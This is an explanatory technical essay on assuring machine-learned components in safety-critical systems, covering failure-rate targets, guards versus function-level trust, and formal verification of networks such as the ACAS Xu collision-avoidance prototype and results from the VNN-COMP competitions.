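# Making AI systems safe by trusting the learned function: proofs, tests, fault resilience and their limits

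## What a claim about a learned function says, and what safety asks of it

Assurance means giving people good reasons to believe a claim about a system, usually that it will never cause harm or will do so only very rarely. Engineers have assured aircraft controls, railway signals and nuclear shutdown systems for decades, relying above all on detailed knowledge of how those systems work. Machine learning makes it harder to rely on such knowledge, because a training program adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match a large set of examples. The result is a *learned function*, a mapping from inputs to outputs that nobody wrote down. One way to make a system that contains a learned function safe is to justify confidence in the function itself, by proof, by testing, or by showing that it keeps working when part of it breaks. Some safety engineers think the effort is better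 spent designing the rest of the system to tolerate the function's mistakes.

### A camera and a brake

In a car with a forward-facing camera, a neural network (layers of simple arithmetic units, with adjustable weights on the connections between them) turns each image into a report of whether a pedestrian is present and where. If the reported position is in the car's path and the gap is closing too fast, other software applies the brakes. In the United States, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires pedestrian braking systems on all new light vehicles. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the September 2029 deadline still stood in spring 2026, but the Department of Transportation was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years. The requirement applies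 to the car, so a maker cannot comply just by showing that its network is accurate.

An engineer who vouches for this arrangement may be making any of three claims. The *correctness claim* is that the function meets its specification, which states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For example, the specification might require the function to report a pedestrian's position to within half a metre whenever one stands between 5 and 60 metres ahead, and to report nothing otherwise. The *fault-tolerance claim* is that the function still meets the specification after something in it breaks, such as when a stray particle flips a bit in the chip's memory. The *vehicle-safety claim* is that the car, with its brakes, tyres, driver and surroundings, will not hurt people more often than some stated rate.

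The function can meet that specification while the car runs someone over, because the brakes had worn down, the report arrived half a second late, or the people who wrote the specification forgot that pedestrians sometimes lie in the road. The function can also violate the specification without causing harm, for example by missing someone on the far pavement. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised June 2025) use the term *system failure* for accidents in which the components meet their own requirements and the harm comes from an interaction that nobody anticipated. Their examples include Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, though they acknowledge that a component fault triggered some such accidents. They still concentrate on component failures, because they judge current learned components unreliable enough to cause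 plenty of trouble on their own.

### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary comes from the older field of dependable computing. A *failure* occurs when a system departs from the behaviour that its specification states or its users expect. A *fault* is the cause of a failure, such as a design mistake or a broken part. The fault produces an *error*, a wrong value in the system's internal state, which may or may not lead to a failure.

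Whether something counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on which level of the system is being described. If the training images contained almost no wheelchairs, that gap is a fault in the pedestrian function. When a wheelchair user comes into view, the wrong numbers inside the network are the error, and the output "no pedestrian" is the function's failure. For the car, the same output is only a fault. It puts an error into the car's internal picture of the road, and the car fails if it then doesn't brake. Much of the disagreement over learned functions is about this step from the function to the car, because anything that catches the wrong output before it reaches the brakes saves the pedestrian without improving the function.

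Bloomfield and Rushby arrange these ideas in a model with four states: OK, Error, Safe Failure and Unsafe Failure. Each strategy for building dependable systems acts on particular transitions between the states. The table applies their model to the camera car.

| Transition | Strategy | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| OK to Error | Fault avoidance: remove the faults, so that the transition never happens | Train and check the function until it misses no pedestrian |
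| Error back to OK | Fault tolerance: detect or mask the error in time | A radar return corrects the missed detection before the car needs to brake |
| Error to Safe Failure, then to OK | Failure management: steer towards harmless failures and recover | The car detects a blinded camera, warns the driver and switches the function off until a garage repairs it |
| Unsafe Failure back to OK | Resilience: recover and adapt after harm | After a collision the maker recalls the model and changes the function |

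In this scheme, recovery means returning to OK from either kind of failure, which usually requires some sacrifice or effort. In Bloomfield and Rushby's railway examples, the operator withdraws a faulty train from service after it halts, or revises the signalling after a crash.

In conventional critical systems, fault avoidance comes first, fault tolerance mostly covers hardware, and resilience is a last resort. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that systems with learned components must rely mainly on fault tolerance, because nobody can currently show that a learned component is free of the relevant faults. They add that fault tolerance needs a safety requirement definite enough for the system to detect when it has entered the error state.

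### Where one in a billion comes from

How rare a failure must be depends on how much harm it would do, and civil aviation has the most developed standard for this. Regulators ask that a catastrophic failure condition, one that would prevent safe flight and landing, not be expected even once in the operational life of all the aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, and from this derive a maximum failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

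European advisers derived the figure from accident records. According to *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, problems with aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of the accidents on record, and it seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse, which meant one serious accident from systems in ten million flight hours. Nobody can check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft together, so the advisers assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could bring it down. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100, as the International Federation of Airworthiness does, allows each condition one accident in a billion hours. The billion-hour figure is therefore partly a convention. It also applies to the aircraft, and the American regulator's current guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), applies the underlying rule to equipment as installed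 on the airplane.

Cars are no easier. Traffic in the United States kills about 40,000 people a year, a little over ten per billion miles. A self-driving car that killed one person per billion miles would, at an average of 30 miles per hour, have a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 10⁻⁷. They doubt that the public would accept that rate. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who pointed out that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. If driverless cars must be a hundred or a thousand times safer than human drivers, their target is at least as strict as the aviation figure.

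*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues) compares a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with the 99% accuracy considered excellent in ordinary AI work, and finds a gap of many orders of magnitude. The gap is real, but the two numbers have different units: the first counts failures per hour, and the second is the share of outputs that are correct. A car's camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour, and a network with 99% accuracy would get about a thousand of them wrong. Most of those mistakes would harm nobody, because the next image corrects them or because nobody was in the way. How many mistakes it takes to hurt someone depends on the rest of the car.

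What safety requires of a learned function also depends on its role. In the running example a person is driving, so a missed pedestrian leaves the driver roughly where they would have been without the braking system, while a false alarm at motorway speed creates a new danger. If the same network is used in a driverless taxi, there may be no backup when it misses a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby grade assurance by the failure rates it can support, from weak (about 10⁻³) through modest (10⁻⁶) to strong (10⁻⁹), though they call their allocation of risks to these grades speculative. A network can be assigned to a grade only after its use has been specified.

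### What training leaves unspecified

An engineer specifies what a conventional component should do before anyone builds it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. It is also unclear how to write a better specification. The one suggested earlier for the pedestrian function uses the word "pedestrian", and no one knows how to state in terms of pixels what makes an image contain one. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between training examples will get an output between theirs. Researchers can deliberately break this assumption by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer.

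The usual procedure for checking software does not work without a complete specification. Bloomfield and Rushby divide that procedure into *intent* (would a system that met the specification satisfy the safety requirements?), *correctness* (does the program meet the specification?) and *innocuity* (is everything else in the program harmless?). Reviewers of ordinary code can work through these questions by reading it. For the pedestrian function, they have no complete specification to compare with the safety requirements, and comparing the function with its examples shows only that it agrees with them. Innocuity may be the hardest to establish, because the function consists of millions or even billions of weights and a reviewer cannot go through them and say what each one does. The National Academies mention a network for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical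 evidence for a bear. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, and a reviewer could not have found it by reading the code. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge recent progress in matching groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but consider it some way short of what assurance requires.

It is still possible to say exactly what the correctness claim measures. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the error of a network N over all possible inputs x as

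G = Σₓ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

Here f(x) is the true answer, the bracket is 1 if the network's answer differs from f(x) and 0 otherwise, and O(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use. Engineers call O the *operational profile*. With errors counted this way, G is the chance that the system fails on a randomly drawn request, which industrial safety standards call the *probability of failure on demand*.

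Bensalem and colleagues split G into three parts, according to the source of the error. Training may have missed the best available weights, the network's architecture may be unable to represent the best function, and the data may be ambiguous, as when two people label the same blurred shape differently. More training cannot reduce the error from ambiguous data. They think a perfect network for a real-world task is unlikely, given how easily people find failures in existing ones. G also gives all mistakes the same weight. Missing a child at ten metres adds no more to G than reporting a lamp post as a person on an empty street, if the two scenes are equally common.

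### The same function on other roads

Because the formula includes O, a failure probability depends on how a function is used as well as on the function itself. Suppose the pedestrian function errs on one image in 100,000 by day and one in 100 by night (invented figures). If 1% of driving happens at night, G is about 1.1 in 10,000. If the same car, with the same weights, goes to people who do 30% of their driving at night, G rises to about 3 in 1,000, or about 27 times higher.

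Engineers handle this partly by declaring an *operating domain*, the conditions for which they make the claim, such as places, weather, speeds and kinds of user. A driver-assistance system's domain might be motorways in daylight and good weather, with a detector that checks the car's position, the light and whether there is fog, and prevents the system from operating outside the domain. The National Academies point out that if the detector itself relies on a learned component, it will make mistakes about whether the car is inside the domain.

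A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it received in training and testing. It can arise because the training data included too few examples from part of the domain, because developers trained on simulated scenes that don't quite resemble real ones, or because the mix of cases changes, as with the night drivers. Training tends to lower the average error by allowing more error on rare cases, so the average error rises when those cases become common. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital that treats veterans or rural people. All of this can happen within the declared domain. In an open world such as a public street, even a car inside its domain will encounter kinds of objects that no training set contained.

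### Trust the function or contain it

Engineers have taken two approaches. In *function-level assurance*, they try to establish that the learned function itself behaves as it should, through careful training, analysis, testing and built-in restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective. In *system-level assurance*, engineers put little or no trust in the function and rely on the parts around it for safety. Typically they add a *guard*, a separate component that checks the function's output while the system runs and can block or replace it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective and favour it.

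Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue for containment using a car much like the one above. Its camera and image analysis can serve adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane keeping and collision avoidance. They count only lane keeping and collision avoidance as safety functions, and neither strictly needs AI. A cable under the road surface could guide the car along its lane, and radar or lidar (ranging by laser) with simple rules could stop it before an obstacle. AI can then be used to make the cruise control smoother. If it behaves oddly, it triggers the safety functions too often, which they class as a reliability problem with a much lighter burden of proof. They also worry that function-level assurance, by requiring the AI itself to be safe, restricts developers to models they can analyse, which are seldom the most capable.

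Where a plant already has an independent safety system, adding AI control barely changes the safety argument, provided the AI cannot interfere with that system. Where safety depends on the ordinary control software, a monitor has to detect trouble and hand control back to that software in time. There may be minutes to do this in a chemical process, but not when a pedestrian steps off a kerb. Winther and Fredriksen concede that a monitor that vets the AI's outputs will discard some that were better than anything the conventional software would have produced, and that in autonomous driving AI is sometimes the only realistic option.

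The system-level position is persuasive because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about a billion hours without a failure. In conventional engineering, reviewers also examine the design, and once they are confident that it contains few faults or none, a feasible amount of testing is enough. Reviewers lack that understanding of a learned function, and more testing cannot replace it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore want engineers to treat learned components as "untrusted black boxes". They think that making the AI itself trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and that attempts to do so yield little credible assurance.

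The best reply on behalf of function-level assurance is that a guard may itself depend on a learned function. Some guards don't. If an unmanned aircraft must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, conventional navigation equipment can tell whether it has left, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back. But a guard against hitting pedestrians has to know where the pedestrians are. If it uses the camera function's output, and that function has missed someone, the guard will miss them too. If it has its own perception system, that system will probably also be a learned function, and we would need grounds to trust it as well. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point in both their report and their position paper. In the report, they also call assured perception a neglected topic to which function-level research could usefully contribute.

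A simple radar brake avoids the regress, but it brakes late and hard, sometimes for a cardboard box, and forward collisions are only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways ones at intersections. They also make fault tolerance conditional on the guard having a definite requirement to check against. The missing specification is therefore a problem for the system-level position too, although "do not drive into anything solid" is much easier to write down than a definition of "pedestrian".

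### How much credit to take

Few people take either extreme position. Bensalem and colleagues, who want provable statistical guarantees for networks, analyze the whole system before turning to the component. The National Academies tell designers to assume that learned perception will never be perfect, but in the same chapter they also call for components to be redesigned to maintain verified levels of accuracy across their entire operating domain.

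Bloomfield and Rushby place safety arguments on a spectrum of *credit*, meaning how much the argument relies on confidence in the learned function. At the system-level extreme, the argument takes no credit for the function, and at the other extreme it takes full credit. Engineers faced much the same choice before machine learning, when they put off-the-shelf software, or software "of uncertain pedigree", into critical equipment.

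The credit given to a learned function can be expressed as a number. Suppose the maker promises that the car will fail to brake for at most one in a million of the pedestrians in its path. With no credit for the camera function, a conventional backup has to meet that figure alone. If the maker can justify the claim that the function misses no more than one in a hundred, the backup can miss up to one in 10,000 of the pedestrians the function misses. That holds only if the two fail independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence at the levels that would matter most, since some scenes are hard for every sensor.

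A more cautious way to take credit for a learned function comes from nuclear power. A plant has an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps it within a safe envelope, and a shutdown system with strong assurance. The safety argument rests on the shutdown system, while the limitation system keeps shutdowns tolerably rare. A learned pedestrian function could serve as the limitation system in a car, braking early and gently so that the crude radar backup seldom has to act. The claim would then be that the function keeps backup interventions tolerably rare, and a rate of one in a hundred or one in a thousand might be enough. Testing can in principle establish such rates, provided the tests follow the real operational profile, which is hard to achieve.

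## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used neural networks whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Unlike the pedestrian detector's inputs, these are quantities engineers can reason about directly, so they can write a requirement in numbers. For example, they can require that a network never indicate a clear path when another aircraft is close and dead ahead. They can then use a program to try to prove that the network meets the requirement for every input the requirement covers.

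### A lookup table in 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft already carry TCAS, a warning system developed in response to midair collisions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes its planned successor, ACAS X. Its designers model each encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty and compute alerts that reduce the chance of a collision without too many unnecessary warnings. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises only on horizontal turns. Its developers first stored the computed advice in a lookup table, but the table took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing it with neural networks, and the resulting 45 networks together take up less than 3 MB.

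The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers picked nine values for the time, combined them with the five possible previous advisories, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

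Each network contains 300 *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, arranged in six layers. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so negative sums become 0.

Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a network could give a wrong advisory at an input between any two tested points. A proof can cover every input in a region. It holds regardless of how often each input occurs, so it remains valid under distribution shift as long as the inputs stay inside the region.

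### What the properties require

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 1 is meant to prevent needless turns. When the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and much slower than the drone, the score for clear of conflict must be at most 1,500. Under property 3, clear of conflict must not have the best score when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards the drone at high speed. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left.

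These requirements are precise but narrow. Property 3 does not apply to an intruder at 2,000 feet, and a network that always recommended a turn into the intruder's path would satisfy it. All ten are *open-loop* properties, meaning each relates a single input to a single output. Whether a drone avoids a collision depends on the series of advisories it follows and on how both aircraft move.

### From a network to equations

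To prove a property, a verification program searches the stated region for an input whose output violates the requirement. Any such input is a counterexample. If the program shows that none exists, the property holds.

Most of this search is easy, because the weighted sums are linear equations and the region and the requirement are linear inequalities, all of which the simplex method handles efficiently. The ReLUs make the search hard. Each is either *active*, with an output equal to its input, or *inactive*, with an output of 0. Once the program fixes the state of every ReLU, only linear constraints remain. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

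Consider a network with one input and two units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose the output must stay below 1.5. The function is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1, but the program has to derive this from the equations. With two units, it can try all four cases. If only the unit for x is active, the output is x, which is at most 1. If only the other unit is active, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. If both or neither are active, x must be 0 and so is the output. The output stays below 1.5 in every case, which proves the property.

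Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex (for "ReLU with simplex"), tries to avoid going through the cases. It treats a unit's input and output as two separate variables and allows them to disagree for a while. The equations in the paper's worked example describe the same two-unit network, and the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and proceeds as follows:

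1. The output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5.
2. The two units must add up to the output, so it raises the output of the first unit to 0.5.
3. That unit's input is still 0, which violates the ReLU rule, so it raises the input to 0.5 as well.
4. The unit's input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct.

Every constraint now holds, and the program has found x = 0.5 without splitting into cases. It splits on a unit only after repairing that unit five times. It also narrows each variable's range as it runs, and if it finds that a unit's input can never be negative, it can mark the unit as permanently active. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

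As far as anyone knows, verification still takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete by encoding any puzzle from a standard class of hard logic puzzles as a network. A method that was fast on every network would therefore solve all of those puzzles quickly.

### The results in 2017

The best general-purpose solver answered three of eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The ten properties were much harder. Reluplex proved Property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours total, and ran out of time on the other four. It proved Property 3 for all 42 networks to which the property applies. It also ran out of time on Property 7, which covers a very wide range of inputs and forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is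 large.

The verifier found counterexamples, but it could not determine whether to drop the requirement or change the network. Property 2 states that clear of conflict should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, which the researchers later decided was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Property 8 failed on an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The researchers could look up the intended answer in the table, which the makers of a pedestrian detector cannot do.

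### Bounds first, cases later

Most of today's leading tools start by calculating bounds. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. In the two-unit example, x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this bound doesn't prove the property. The bound is loose because both units depend on the same x and cannot both output 1, but the calculation treats them as independent.

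Splitting the input range at x = 0 and repeating the calculation on each half solves this problem. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is exactly 0, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same result with the units swapped. The sum therefore stays below 1.5 on both halves, which proves the property.

This procedure is called *branch and bound*. The program calculates bounds, and if they are too loose it splits the problem, either by dividing an input range or by fixing a unit as active or inactive. It continues until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. It needs fewer splits when the bounds are tighter.

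Bounding each unit by a straight line in x instead of a fixed number can give tighter bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the program adds the two lines, x cancels out and leaves an upper bound of 1, so the property follows without any split. Other tools track the shared input with *zonotopes*, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as sets of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. In deep networks, these approximations become looser with every layer, so splitting is usually still necessary.

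A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved holds, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that on large networks, verifiers usually keep soundness and give up completeness, so they sometimes have to answer "unknown".

### How far the tools had come by 2026

Since 2020 researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 benchmarks in the main track the year before. α,β-CROWN,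 which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won both times. In 2026 it solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

The ACAS Xu properties have become easy to check. Three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property in the competition, each within the 116-second limit. These included Property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on selected benchmarks.

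| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
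| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, although some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. It left 77 instances unresolved on transformers less than a thousandth of that size. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are restricted to +1 and −1.

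The tools also make mistakes. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, and eight of the 13 tools received penalties. Agate, a new tool, had 955 penalties, many of them because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include answers with a missing counterexample, so we cannot tell from them how often a tool claimed to have proved a property that is false.

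False proofs are also hard to catch, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks were designed to expose errors. One encodes logic puzzles with known solutions, and the other hides counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them. The winner's only penalty came from the second benchmark.

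### A substitute specification for images

The image benchmarks have no equivalent of Property 3, because nobody can write one in pixels. Most of them use *local robustness* instead. A network is locally robust at an image x, with radius ε, if it gives the same label to every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε:

if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then label(x′) = label(x)

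In the vision-transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. The definition also works for other kinds of input. Katz and colleagues applied it to an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At one, the advisory was stable at a radius of 0.025 but not at 0.05. Larger radii took much longer to check. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1.

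Local robustness means that a network's output stays the same for all inputs near a given one, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is correct. A pedestrian detector that output "no pedestrian" for every image would be locally robust everywhere, at any radius. Researchers therefore start from test images that people have labelled. If the network classifies such an image correctly, a robustness proof shows that it gives the same correct label to all the images around it.

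The usefulness of such a proof depends on how large the surrounding set is. The MetaRoom benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report covers changes caused by a moving camera, which are relevant to cars, but only for movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. If a pedestrian takes one step, the new image is far outside any such set, and the proof no longer applies.

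Training a network to be provably robust over larger sets of inputs makes it less accurate. The competition report gives figures for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One network, trained for a radius of 2/255, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% were both correctly classified and stable within that radius. When the researchers trained the same architecture for a radius of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%, which would make the network of little use in a braking system even if its answers were stable.

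Another benchmark comes closer to the specification that a car needs. It uses a trained generator that takes the distance to a vehicle ahead, along with four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a camera image. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires this estimate to match the distance given to the generator, so the estimate must be correct, not just consistent. The best tools solved 20 of 21 instances, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. A proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that those images resemble what a real camera records.

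### Rounding errors and proof certificates

A proof about a network normally treats it as a function on the real numbers, but computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1.00 gives 1.01. Because the order of addition can change the result, the same network can give slightly different outputs on different chips or in different versions of the same software.

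Rounding undermines proofs in two ways. The verifier may round, and so declare a property proved when it is false. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected any error above 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. The network on the aircraft also rounds, so its outputs can differ from those of the function in the proof even if the verifier makes no errors.

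In earlier years the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026 they required each counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly and ran the network on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because an answer very close to the boundary may still depend on how the reference software rounds. One tool, PyRAT, is designed to remain sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

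A more general answer to errors in the verifier is to require a *proof certificate*, a record that a much simpler program can check. A counterexample is already easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the input and look at the output. A certificate that no counterexample exists has to cover every allowed input. For the two-unit network, it would list the split at x = 0 and give a contradiction for each half. In the half where x is positive, a violation would require x to be at least 1.5, but the input range only allows x up to 1. A checker can confirm this contradiction in exact arithmetic, regardless of how the verifier found it.

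With certificates, it would matter much less who wrote the verifier, or how. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was largely the work of an AI coding agent that two researchers at Stony Brook University directed over two months. It solved 3,108 instances without a penalty, but that is a test result, and verification was meant to do better than testing. In 2017, Katz and colleagues suggested checkable proofs as a next step. Researchers have since developed ways to produce them, but the competition still doesn't require them, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. Even then, a certificate in exact arithmetic wouldn't establish how the network behaves on a chip that rounds, and no certificate can show that the property proved was the right one.

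### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify than the ACAS Xu networks. Besides simple units, they contain *attention*, which multiplies variable quantities together to compute how much each part of the input should draw on every other part. The two vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another to make verification easier. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of the 200 instances.

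A tool called ACT claimed to have solved all 200 instances, and the organisers gave it full marks. But the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all the instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. A program that always answered "proved" would probably have got the same score. ACT may well be right, but it had ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its result needs independent confirmation.

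The competition's main language benchmark covers only a small part of the system. A language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 4,000 parameters then decides, for example, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a machine. The verifier examines only the classifier. The designers generated many rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The classifier must give the correct answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 cases. These points need not correspond to any actual sentence, so it is unclear how many are mistakes a user could trigger.

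Work on complete language models is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, for small changes to five sample inputs. These bounds apply to a quantity inside the model and do not guarantee anything about the text it produces.

Better bounds also cannot remove the need for a compact description of the inputs being verified. Language models process *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only feed inputs to the model and observe the outputs would, in the worst case, have to try every one. To do better, it has to examine the model's internals and work with a compactly described set of inputs,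 such as all the strings that match a given pattern. For ACAS Xu, a few ranges of distance, angle and speed provide that description. Nobody has an equivalent for everything a user might type. Checking a single output, however, such as a mathematical proof the model has written, requires no such description.

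## The same network in simulated flight, and a guard around it

Each of the ten properties that Reluplex checked concerns a single advisory. A drone in an encounter may follow sixty or more advisories, one every second, and each turn it makes changes the network's inputs for the next advisory. Suppose a network alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" whenever an intruder was close and straight ahead. It would satisfy Property 3, which only forbids "clear of conflict" from having the best score, but the drone would weave along a nearly straight line into the other aircraft. Ruling this out requires a *closed-loop* analysis, which covers the network and the moving aircraft together. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues report didn't include one for ACAS Xu.

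### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the drone obeys every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system faces much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

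They counted a near-collision whenever the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left, and checked for one every second. Every encounter had to start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the system's operating range. The drone could fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

Bak and Tran simplified the network's part in this by rounding the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them on. All states in the same grid cell then get the same advisory, so a single run of the network settles the whole cell. Nobody has to reason about ReLUs, and the method works for a network of any size or design. The search then runs backwards in time:

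1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small sets. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 sets.
2. For one set, calculate where both aircraft must have been a second earlier. This calculation is exact, because the equations of motion are linear for a fixed rate of turn.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell in that earlier set. Keep the cells where they issue the advisory that leads to the near-collision, and discard the rest.
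4. If a remaining cell is more than 60,760 feet out, a legal encounter ends in a near-collision. If no cells remain, no encounter leads to this set. Otherwise, go back another second.

If the search finds no legal start for any of the sets, the rounded system is safe. When the search found one, Bak and Tran simulated the encounter forwards from it using the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft then missed each other, they made the grid finer and searched again.

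### Four collisions and a narrow proof

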